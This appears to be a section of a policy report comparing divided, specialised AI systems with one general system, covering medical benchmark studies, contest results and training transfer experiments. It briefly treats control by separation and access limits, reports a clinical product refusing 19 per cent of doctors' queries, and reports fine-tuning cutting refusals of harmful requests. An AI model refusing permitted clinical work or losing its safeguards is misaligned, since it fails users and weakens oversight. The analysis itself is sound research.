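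Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, described the general condition for cheap division in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions inside its parts are strong and those between the parts are weak but not negligible. One of his examples is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls. The air inside a room soon reaches an even temperature, while heat passes slowly from one room to the next. A simple way to write the idea is

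x(t + 1) = (D + εC) x(t)

where x(t) is the state of the whole system at time t, D contains the effects inside each part, C contains the effects between parts, and ε is a small number. If ε is zero, the parts are fully independent. If it is small, an engineer can treat them as independent over short periods, and over longer ones needs only a summary of what the other parts are doing.

Where this condition holds, separate AI systems can coordinate by exchanging occasional summaries, which take few resources and can be read by people. But ε can change, since bank supervision and military planning barely affect each other in an ordinary week but may affect each other every hour during a war that sets off a bank run. The disadvantage of keeping the systems separate therefore depends on how often such periods occur and how quickly officials can open a channel between the systems.

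### Predictions and events since 2019

The least accurate prediction was about how models would be trained. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett reads the 2019 report as predicting that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that need the least computing, though he allows that Drexler may not have meant this. The prediction was reasonable while training budgets were tiny, but OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 only a month after the report, and developers have since come to adapt general base models to many tasks. Barnett illustrates why with the trillion-dollar example of shared training costs. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledges that he had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services.

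Barnett also cites base models as evidence against Hanson's argument that innovation rarely comes in large lumps, because once a sufficiently general model exists, many tasks become cheap to automate at about the same time. He concludes that only a few firms could supply such models, and that a firm with a hundredth of the leader's training computation would have almost no customers. Korinek and Vipra's 2024 count of vendors suggests the market has room for somewhat more suppliers, although a company only had to beat a model that was then 18 months old to be counted. In Barnett's view, concentration could let a flaw in one base model spread through the economy, but it could also help safety by leaving governments few developers to control. He thinks these effects may roughly cancel out.

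Drexler's forecast of many bounded products has held up much better. Companies sell translation, coding help and medical question answering as distinct services, adapting general models to each through fine-tuning and instructions. Barnett expects running costs to preserve this variety, with small models for jobs such as translation and very general ones for jobs such as running a company. But the limits on these products are weaker than those Drexler first had in mind. A system that had learned only to translate could not plan an attack, but a benefits assistant built on a general model may well be able to, and the state has to rely on instructions and access controls to keep that ability from being used.

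The claim that unified agents offer no compelling value looks weaker than it did in 2019. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that language models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that such agents seemed likely to be developed. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says companies are pushing towards agents because users want them and supplying them makes business sense, much as Gwern had predicted. But users who want agents may not want a single agent that does everything, and Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that such an agent would be worth more than a group of task-focused ones.

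Shah's forecast that a unified agent will outperform structured systems at most tasks remains open. So does Ngo's claim that human-readable interfaces are uncompetitive. Both sides argued mainly from analogies with brains, firms and earlier software, which don't settle how much performance a state would lose by dividing its AI. A useful test would give the unified and divided systems the same tasks and computing budget.

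## General and specialised systems compared on the same tasks

Drexler and his critics argued from analogy. Researchers have since tested general and specialised systems on many of the same tasks, though rarely with equal computing budgets. Some of the most useful comparisons come from medicine, because hospitals have to choose between general chatbots and products sold for clinical use. The results conflict, partly because some specialised systems are trained from scratch while others contain a general model. A state that buys a specialised system to avoid depending on general models may therefore still depend on one.

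### Two studies of doctors' questions

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a study by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues at the NYU Langone hospital system in New York and the University of Texas at Austin. The team compared three general models with two clinical products. OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, and UpToDate Expert AI comes from the company behind a widely used clinical reference work. An earlier version of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), tested older models on public questions only. The journal's reviewers objected, and the team added questions from real clinical work.

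The final study had three parts. In the first, the systems answered 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In the second, they responded to 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. In the third, they answered 100 queries that clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve doctors, three per answer, rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. As a control, the team included the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. The scores below come from Dennstädt's *Medicine*, a report for the technology site heise.

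| System | Type | Exam questions (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Hospital queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | general | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | general | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | clinical | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | clinical | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | search summary | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

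The general models won all three tests, but by very different margins. GPT-5.2 beat OpenEvidence by 25 points on HealthBench, while Claude beat it by less than one point on the exam. On the hospital queries, the lowest-rated general model was 0.28 points ahead of the better clinical product. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84. UpToDate refused 19 per cent of the queries, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for the general models. All twelve doctors ranked the general models above the clinical products, but they found no significant difference between the systems in harmful or invented content.

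In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had built HealthBench, that an OpenAI model had done all the marking in the first version, and that another OpenAI model had scored highest. The team switched to a panel of three models from different companies, but these were the same three models it was testing. The general models may also have been trained on the exam questions and HealthBench, since both are public. The hospital queries had never been public, and the team agreed that the doctors' ratings of the answers to them were its main evidence.

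The reviewer also objected that the team had queried the general models through programming interfaces but had typed its questions to the clinical products into web pages, where hidden instructions or length limits could affect the answers. The team replied that the clinical products had no public programming interface. It declined to equalise the length and format of the answers, because doctors receive both along with the content. The test dates also favoured the general models, because the team gave them the exam and HealthBench questions in February 2026, after giving the same questions to OpenEvidence in September 2025 and UpToDate in November. The team tested all the systems in the same month only on the hospital queries.

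Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026, and used 187 HealthBench questions as a check. Each of 149 doctors saw pairs of anonymous answers to questions from their own specialty and chose the better answer on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The doctors made 1,156 comparisons on the OpenEvidence questions.

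The main measure was the *win difference*:

(wins − losses) / number of comparisons

A system that doctors always prefer scores 100 per cent, and one that wins as often as it loses scores zero. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 per cent, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first on the other four measures, with its largest lead, 38.8 per cent, on source quality. The scores measure how often doctors preferred an answer, but not how much better it was. Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence won 45 per cent of the accuracy comparisons and lost 15 per cent, and doctors rated the other 40 per cent about equal. When Feng and colleagues counted only cases where a doctor called one answer "much better", OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell to 9.6 per cent.

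### Why the two studies disagree

OpenEvidence supplied the questions for the study it won, helped plan the data collection, emailed the doctors and paid those who took part. None of the researchers works for the company. They fixed their statistical plan in advance, analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. These steps make a biased analysis unlikely, but they cannot correct a biased sample of doctors. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors and only 1.8 per cent responded. About half of those who finished had OpenEvidence accounts. They gave it a win difference of 33.8 per cent on accuracy, and those without accounts gave it 22.6 per cent, so familiarity with the product explains only part of its lead.

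*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the NYU team of an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company claims that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests under the journal's rules.

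The disagreement more likely comes from the source of the questions. Each team took its real questions from users of one of the competing systems, the hospital's GPT in one study and OpenEvidence in the other. Doctors probably ask the two systems different things. Adam Rodman, a physician who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as drug doses, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If many doctors do the same, each study favoured the system whose users supplied the questions. Feng and colleagues also left out follow-up questions and requests for translation, paperwork or summaries, which a hospital might also want from an AI assistant.

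But different questions cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because both teams used HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored more than 14 points below every general model on HealthBench, yet in the other study it had a win difference of 14.1 per cent on accuracy with the HealthBench questions. AI models in the NYU study checked each HealthBench answer against a fixed list of criteria, while the other team's doctors compared two answers and used their own judgement. The fixed criteria may matter more than who applied them, because when Feng and colleagues asked three general models to repeat the doctors' comparisons, those models also generally put OpenEvidence first.

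The versions of the systems and the way doctors saw the answers also differed. Feng and colleagues tested the June 2026 version of OpenEvidence through a programming interface and displayed every answer in the same format, which could have removed some of the layout problems that hurt its clarity score at NYU. Doctors also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons. When its answer was longer, its win difference on accuracy was slightly positive.

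General and specialised systems were probably close in quality on doctors' questions in the first half of 2026, close enough that the choice of questions and marking method determined which kind scored higher. Neither study shows that a hospital would be much worse off choosing the kind that scored lower. All three developers of the general systems have since announced newer models, so the ranking may already have changed again.

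It is also unclear what kind of specialised system the doctors were judging. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes that the clinical companies do not publish their architectures, base models or training methods. One of the journal's reviewers described both products as large language models at their core. Either company could have fine-tuned a general model or given one access to medical literature. A victory for OpenEvidence is therefore good evidence that domain-specific work improves performance, but weak evidence that a model with entirely separate training would do as well.

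### Other medical comparisons

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online medical communities where verified doctors give advice, so that models are less likely to have seen the questions in training. It turns the doctors' advice into marking criteria. GPT-5.2 came first of 38 models with 39.2 per cent. Baichuan M3, a medical model, scored 25.6 per cent, behind three general models but ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were further apart than either was from the medical model, so a hospital that rejected the specialist could still have chosen a worse model. However, the marker was again an OpenAI model, which may have favoured answers written in the style of OpenAI's models.

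The errors in this test suite suggest what kind of specialisation might help. In between 35 and 48 per cent of failures, the model did not fit medical knowledge to the particular patient, for instance by ignoring something that ruled out the usual treatment. Most models did worse on cases newer than their training data, but recovered much of the loss when Yan and colleagues gave them relevant medical documents. A product built around a general model can supply such documents without training a new model.

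Comparisons that mix old and new models cannot isolate the effect of specialisation. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones, though MedGemma-27B often came second. The researchers warn that this doesn't show medical fine-tuning to be ineffective, because the models also differed in age, scale of training and overall ability. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* makes a fairer comparison, between Google's MedGemma and Gemma 3, the general model closest to it. MedGemma performed only slightly worse on general tests. It beat much larger general models on some medical images, and its 4-billion-parameter version needed about a five-hundredth as much computing as the most demanding model in the comparison.

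Safety tests may also rank systems differently from knowledge tests. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* pointed to NOHARM, a test of the safety of medical recommendations, where a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one. The NYU team accepted that tests of knowledge and communication may miss some clinical risks.

Medical imaging tasks differ because the systems do not need to converse or write. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) compared models that diagnose eye disease from scans and photographs. The specialised base model, RETFound, had 303 million parameters and was trained on retinal images. The general models were mostly a tenth of that size and were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same eye images.

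Small models first trained on everyday photographs did best on three of the four tasks. RETFound did best only on the hardest task, grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy, where it was right 71 per cent of the time. Many of the differences were tiny. For diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, the best small model scored 99.24 per cent and RETFound 99.06, a gap of a few images at most. All of these models were specialised systems after fine-tuning, so the result applies only to the choice of base model. A health ministry could build a cheap, narrow diagnostic model without first training a base model on medical images.

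### Programming and mathematics contests

Specialised and general systems have repeatedly overtaken each other in contests. For example, OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for secondary school students. The system was a version of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model with extra training on code and a search procedure that engineers had designed by hand for the contest. It fell well short of a gold medal under the official limit of 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's next general model, o3, later passed the gold threshold within the same limit and without that procedure. The result shows how quickly a developer can lose the benefit of such work when the general model improves. It doesn't show that the procedure was useless, because o3 was a newer and stronger model and attempted the problems after the event.

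Mathematics followed a similar path. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad from two specialised systems. One of them, AlphaProof, searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores from general reasoning models, which read the problems in ordinary language and answered within the contest's time limit. Google DeepMind's model was still partly specialised, because it had been given extra training on proofs and advice on olympiad problems. The general models also lost the advantage of automatic checking, so human experts had to check their proofs.

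In September 2026 the programming record went back to a specialised system, built by NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of NVIDIA's general models were fine-tuned on solutions to 22,000 contest problems and then given a search procedure called GenCorrect. For each problem, a model writes up to 200 candidate programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses the scores to try again. After five rounds it has used all 50 submissions allowed.

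The smaller model scored 130 points out of 600 on the 2025 problems with a single attempt. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewarded programs that worked, raised its score to 291, and adding the GenCorrect search raised it to 468, above the gold threshold of 438. After training, the small model beat NVIDIA's much larger general model on a single attempt, while using 3 billion parameters per token instead of 55 billion. This is strong evidence that specialisation can reduce running costs for a narrow task that an office performs very often.

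The large model gained much less from specialised training than the small one. Its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems rose from 45.5 to 50.7 per cent, while the small model's rose from 21.7 to 48.5 per cent. This is partly because the large model's specialised training was shorter, but also because a strong base model leaves less for specialisation to add. The study suggests that a developer with enough computing power may get better results from lightly adapting a strong model than from extensive training of a weaker one.

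For the live contest in August 2026, the team trained the large model on solutions from GLM-5.2, a general model from a Chinese company. The resulting system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The organisers did not supervise the run, which used up to 760 of NVIDIA's advanced processors. The team had also compressed the model to run 3.7 times faster. This lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4 to 52.8 per cent, but the loss was worth accepting because the faster model could make many more attempts.

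GLM-5.2 scored 66 per cent on the same single-attempt test, so the general teacher model still outperformed its specialised student. Measuring how much the fine-tuning contributed to the record would require running GLM-5.2 with the same search procedure and processors. The special changes for the live contest may not have mattered much either. Ficek and colleagues averaged 521.72 in five later runs with the ordinary search procedure, and the best run beat the live score.

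All the systems that set these contest records contain a language model that began with broad training. The records show that developers can benefit from specialising a general model, but not that they could have reached the same level without a general model.

### Expert instructions for writing processor code

A developer can also specialise a general model without changing its weights, by giving it expert documents, tools and a set procedure. *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this still helps in writing *kernels*, the short programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run, and experts may spend months improving one.

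In a setup called JustGoal, a general coding agent received a goal, a few rules and access to the processor, but no expert material on making kernels faster. Its kernels beat the libraries that human experts maintain on eight of ten operations. They also beat the fastest published kernel from specialised agents on five of the nine operations for which there was one. Those specialised agents used various models and budgets, so the comparison with them cannot isolate the value of expertise.

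A second experiment used the same model, Claude Fable 5.1, in both the general and the specialised setup. The specialised setup was a reconstruction of KDA-0.5, a system from MIT that adds a library of kernel knowledge, measuring tools and a two-agent procedure. The scores below are average speeds relative to an existing expert or contest kernel, so a score above 1 means the new kernel was faster.

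| Task | JustGoal | KDA-0.5 reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Write a kernel for one input size | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Cover every listed input size in one run | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Expert material brought no overall gain on the narrow task but made the kernels 37 per cent faster on the broad one. This is the opposite of what one might expect if specialisation helped most with narrow work. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model could optimise a single case unaided but struggled to split a large job into sensible parts. A state might see the same pattern if a general agent can draft one contract well but needs a set procedure to manage a thousand.

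The benefit also depends on the model. JustGoal's average for single input sizes was 0.51 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.18 with the newer Fable 5.1. In a small test on three kernels, the most useful addition was an instruction to use a standard tool that shows where a program loses time. It made all three faster, while the elaborate two-agent procedure made one much slower. An agency that builds a detailed procedure around one model should test it again with the next, because some of the instructions may have become unnecessary or harmful.

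There are two reasons not to dismiss the experts yet. First, the reconstruction was weaker than the original system, averaging 0.91 against 1.29 on nine cases where both were available. JustGoal averaged 1.20 on those cases. Second, the expert setup checked its work more reliably, because an official test blocked any kernel that failed. With Claude Opus 5, every kernel from the expert setup passed a later check, compared with nine of JustGoal's twelve on the same operations. With Fable 5.1, all twelve of JustGoal's kernels passed, but only 22 of 26 did on seven other operations. Keeping an independent test seems more valuable than keeping every expert instruction. Neither setup can provide that test for the other, because both run on the same model.

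### Where narrow systems still lead

Narrow systems lead most clearly on tasks that are not mainly about language. The strongest chess engines examine millions of positions per second, which a language model cannot do by generating text. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and it outputs the positions of atoms. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. The AI model learned from decades of global weather records and predicts values such as temperature and wind on a grid covering the Earth.

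In these fields, developers have large amounts of accurate data and a precise measure of success, and they can design the system around the form of the data. A general model's knowledge of law or history adds almost nothing, although the model can still run a narrow system and explain its output.

In defence and finance, radar processing and card-fraud detection also involve streams of measurements, and the operator often learns later whether the system was right. Narrow models trained from scratch are likely to remain competitive on these tasks, so keeping separate models for them need not worsen results. Drafting a campaign plan or judging whether a bank's explanation is credible is closer to the doctors' questions, where general and specialised systems probably both depend on a general model.

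None of these comparisons tested a military plan or a decision in bank supervision, and success in medicine may not carry over to those fields. Medicine has a large public literature, and specialists can usually say whether an answer is sound. A military planner faces an opponent who conceals information and adapts to the plan, and the planner gets few chances in a war to learn whether the advice was good. In finance, a forecast that is accurate when one bank uses it may fail when every bank acts on it. Even in medicine, better answers do not guarantee better care. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems will improve patients' health.

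High average scores are also a poor measure of rare failures. If a system makes no serious mistakes in 100 independent test cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a benefits agency with a million requests a day would make 30,000 serious mistakes a day. To bring the upper limit down to one in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 test cases without a serious mistake. Neither medical study came close to that number, and military planners might never have so many realistic cases.

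Scores also don't measure what a system costs to run. OpenEvidence is free to verified clinicians in the United States because it sells advertising, while an individual subscription to UpToDate's product costs about $699 a year and vendors of general models charge by the token. These prices depend on how the companies earn money as well as on computing costs. NVIDIA's contest score depended on hundreds of processors, which few offices could reserve for a single question. A government would need to compare systems at the request volume, speed and error rate its own work requires. It would also have to make vendors disclose which model each product contains, because two specialised products with different names and scores may run on the same weights.

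## Training experiments: when one domain helps another

Controlled training experiments can isolate the effect of training one model for several functions, which comparisons of finished products cannot do. Researchers hold model size and computation fixed, vary the mix of domains in the training data, and test the model on each domain. If a model trained on law and medicine does better on law than one trained on law alone, there is *transfer* from medicine to law, and if it does worse, there is *interference*.

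Joint and specialist models are hard to compare at equal computation. If two specialists each train on 10 billion tokens, a joint model trained on 10 billion sees only half as much text from each domain, while one trained on 20 billion uses as much computation as both specialists together. The second comparison is fairer for a state choosing between one model and two, but many experiments match neither budget exactly.

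Pre-training once saves a state from repeating the fixed cost, even if its functions have nothing in common, whereas transfer saves money only when the functions are similar enough that examples from one reduce the number another needs. In Pulley and Humphrey's formula, transfer therefore belongs to the cost complementarity term, a₁₂, and not to the fixed cost, a₀. Transfer can also help an office that has already used all its records. The office cannot buy more of them, so without transfer it may never reach the quality of a joint model. Interference is a diseconomy of scope, because the developer has to make up for it with more training or with a larger model that costs more to run.

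### Law, medicine and accounting

In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025), Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues took four general base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and trained them further on Portuguese web pages. One dataset had 58 billion tokens covering all subjects. The other three each had the 8.4 billion tokens that a classifier rated most relevant to law, medicine or accounting. Every run used 58.7 billion tokens, so the specialized models went through their smaller datasets seven times. The team then measured the probability each model gave to the correct answers on Brazilian professional exams from 2023 and 2024.

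The specialist models did better than the general models on their own exams at every size. In law, they also reached their best score with less training. The table gives the training each model needed to reach its best score on the legal exams. The figures for the general models follow from the ratios Malaquias Junior and colleagues report, and computation is estimated at the usual 6 operations per parameter per token.

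| Model size | Legal specialist | General model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33.6 billion tokens (0.3 × 10²¹ operations) | about 54 billion tokens (0.5 × 10²¹) | 1.6 |
| 14 billion | 12.6 billion tokens (1.1 × 10²¹ operations) | about 54 billion tokens (4.6 × 10²¹) | 4.3 |

The ratio rose with model size, although the team had expected specialisation to matter less in larger models, which have more room for both kinds of knowledge. As models grew, the specialists' lead in exam scores seemed to widen in medicine and accounting but showed no clear trend in law.

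The ratio is also the number of domains at which one general run starts to need fewer tokens than separate ones. If every domain needed as little training as law, four specialists at 14 billion parameters would need about 50 billion tokens, slightly fewer than the one general model. At 1.5 billion parameters, two specialists would already need more than the general model. A state with three functions could therefore adapt a large model separately for each function using fewer tokens than one broad adaptation.

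The 4.3 figure probably overstates the advantage. It compares the training each model needed to reach its own best score, and those scores differed. The general models peaked near the end of their runs and might have kept improving. The largest legal specialist peaked after only one and a half passes through its data, perhaps because large models memorise repeated text sooner. The trend is also based on only four model sizes and one collection of web pages.

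### The specialisation tax

Tuning a model for one domain can weaken it in others, a loss sometimes called a *specialisation tax*. On general exams in Portuguese, the Brazilian specialists did worse than the general models, which were trained on every subject. On 4,688 general questions in English, the larger specialists kept more of their original knowledge than the general models did, because they reached their best legal scores after less additional training. Most of the tax in this experiment came from general knowledge that the specialists never gained.

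The tax can be much higher with other training methods. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate 40,000 worked solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempted problems from a set of 48,000, and a program rewarded correct answers. A third version used reinforcement learning on the same mathematics with 5,000 coding problems added. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

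| Test | Before | Imitation, maths | Reinforcement, maths | Reinforcement, maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 46.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 36.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| Use of software tools | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 20.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 |
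| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 70.6 |

Training by imitation produced the model that was best at mathematics, but that model also lost the most ability in other areas. A benefits office could accept a model that had lost its ability to program, but it needs one that follows instructions. The fall in refusals also matters, because nobody had trained the model to accept harmful requests. A state that tests a general model for safety should repeat the tests after specialising it.

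Some of this loss may be easier to repair than it appears from the scores. On two other tests, the imitation-trained model scored exactly zero, more likely because its answers were in the wrong format than because it had lost all the relevant knowledge. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was also 50 times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning. A lower rate might have preserved more of the model's abilities.

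### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Earlier studies suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped a model's general ability. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested over 20 reasoning models and ran a controlled experiment. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalised well beyond mathematics, while those trained by imitation did not. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), training models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics preserved or slightly raised their scores in general reasoning and coding.

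The results from Cheng, Huang and colleagues are less reassuring. In the table, mathematical training improved Qwen3 at programming and planning but weakened its use of tools. When the team trained Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on the same mathematics problems, several effects reversed. Its planning score fell from 69.3 to 65.0 per cent, and its tool score rose from 43.3 to 52.6. A government therefore cannot assume that a transfer result from one base model will hold for the next one it buys.

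The coding problems provide stronger evidence of transfer. Both Qwen3 runs had 200 training steps with 512 problems per step, so the coding problems replaced some of the mathematics problems. The model trained with code still did better at mathematics, scoring 46.2 per cent on the 2024 contest against 33.1 without code, and 31.4 against 25.2 on the 2025 contest.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these patterns by how a model chooses among strategies. When they sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions, the model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before mathematical training and 2.66 afterwards. In their simplified theory, training eliminates every strategy that it does not favour and leaves the relative frequency of the others unchanged. If M is the set of strategies that work on a new task and S is the set that training favours, the chance of choosing a working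 strategy becomes

P(S and M) / P(S)

where P is the probability before training. Suppose that a model uses strategies A, B, C and D in 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of its answers, and that only B and D work on the new task. It chooses a working strategy 40 per cent of the time. If training favours B and C, the chance rises to 30/50, or 60 per cent. If training favours A and C, it falls to zero. The theory explains how the same training can help one task and ruin another, but an agency could not easily predict in advance which strategies its own work requires.

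### A worked example of joint training

Calculating the gain from joint training requires a model trained on each domain alone and a model trained on both. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes all of these. The team used reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with about 20,000 mathematics problems, 12,000 coding problems and 7,800 logic puzzles. The scores are percentages, averaged over two or three tests in each domain.

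| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.48 | 67.46 | 9.07 |
| Mathematics | 47.48 | 64.23 | 22.42 |
| Code | 19.17 | 73.95 | 22.55 |
| Puzzles | 29.47 | 71.35 | 61.98 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.22 | 75.06 | 25.34 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.72 | 44.90 | 49.78 |

A buyer who needs mathematics and code can use two specialists, which score 47.48 and 73.95 in their own domains, or one joint model, which scores 47.22 and 75.06. The joint model loses 0.26 points in mathematics and gains 1.11 in code, an average gain of 0.43 points per domain, which is practically zero. One of the three mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the mathematics average by 1.1 points. One model can therefore replace two with no visible loss of quality, but there is no clear benefit from transfer.

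The model trained jointly on mathematics and puzzles scored 2.24 points higher than the specialist in mathematics but 12.20 points lower than the specialist in puzzles, an average loss of almost 5 points per domain. Its code score also fell to 44.90, far below the score before any training. When Li and colleagues trained on all three domains, the code score recovered to about 73.6, but the puzzle score was still more than 12 points below the specialist's.

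The joint runs had more data than the single-domain runs, so extra training may explain part of the gains. It is a poor explanation for the losses, and the wording of the prompt is a better explanation for some of them. The same puzzle-trained model scored between 3 and 64 per cent on one coding test, depending on the prompt template. An office that sees a sudden drop in performance after joint training should try other prompts before paying for a separate model.

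Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found far less interference. They took 3,000 examples from each of six domains and trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, either on one domain or on all 18,000 examples. The mixed-domain models usually matched the single-domain models and sometimes beat them. The balance of the data may explain the difference between the studies, since puzzles were only 28 per cent of the mathematics-and-puzzles mix in the other one. The mixed-domain models also had six times as many examples as each single-domain model, so this experiment does not show how they would compare given the same amount of training.

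Performance on mathematics, code and science improved even when the training data came from other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting the output of programs, and answering questions about tables improved very little without training examples of the same kind. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the base model had already learned a lot about mathematics, code and science in pre-training, and that reinforcement learning in almost any domain could help the model use that knowledge.

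A specialised model can still do better in its own field. The team later trained a 32-billion-parameter model on its full collection of 92,000 problems and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size from another project that had concentrated on mathematics. The team's model scored 45.2 per cent on a set of logic puzzles, while Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5 per cent. On the 2024 mathematics contest, Open-Reasoner-Zero led by 47.5 per cent to 34.9.

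### Languages and robots

Researchers can add languages to a model one at a time, which makes it easier to measure how domains compete for space. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained 774 models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure transfer between two languages, they trained a model on equal amounts of both and counted the tokens it needed to match a model trained on one. If the single-language model used d tokens and the bilingual model needed T in total, the score is

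2 − T/d

A score of zero means that one bilingual model takes as much training as two separate ones. If the bilingual model needs 2.2 times as many tokens as the single-language model, the score is −0.2. In models of 2 billion parameters, the average was −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so interference was more common than transfer. The team measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. Closely related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian did help each other. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much the second helped the first.

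The team also fitted a formula for models that serve many languages:

L = L₀ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

Here L is the prediction error in one language, L₀ the error that no amount of training removes, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. The other letters are constants. The positive estimate for φ (0.11) means that each added language takes up some of the model's capacity, and the negative estimate for ψ (−0.04) means that each language needs slightly less data of its own as languages are added. To serve four times as many languages at the same quality, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data in total.

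Based on those two numbers, training the joint model takes about 3.84 times as much computation as training one model for a quarter of the languages. Training four such models separately would take 4 times as much, so the degree of scope economies, S, is (4 − 3.84)/3.84, or about 4 per cent. The joint model is also 40 per cent larger than each separate model, so it needs about 40 per cent more arithmetic to process each token in use. Once the models have processed roughly as many tokens as one of the four was trained on, this extra arithmetic cancels out the whole saving from training.

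This calculation assumes that every language has enough text. When text is scarce, a shared base helps much more. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch in one language with models fine-tuned from a multilingual base. The fine-tuned models were better until training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the multilingual base, which is realistic for a government that can download one.

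Adding languages reduced performance less in larger models, and the loss may not be inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, for one definition of quality, the capacity a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Its experiments still showed a loss, and its size depended on the data, the computation and the evaluation method.

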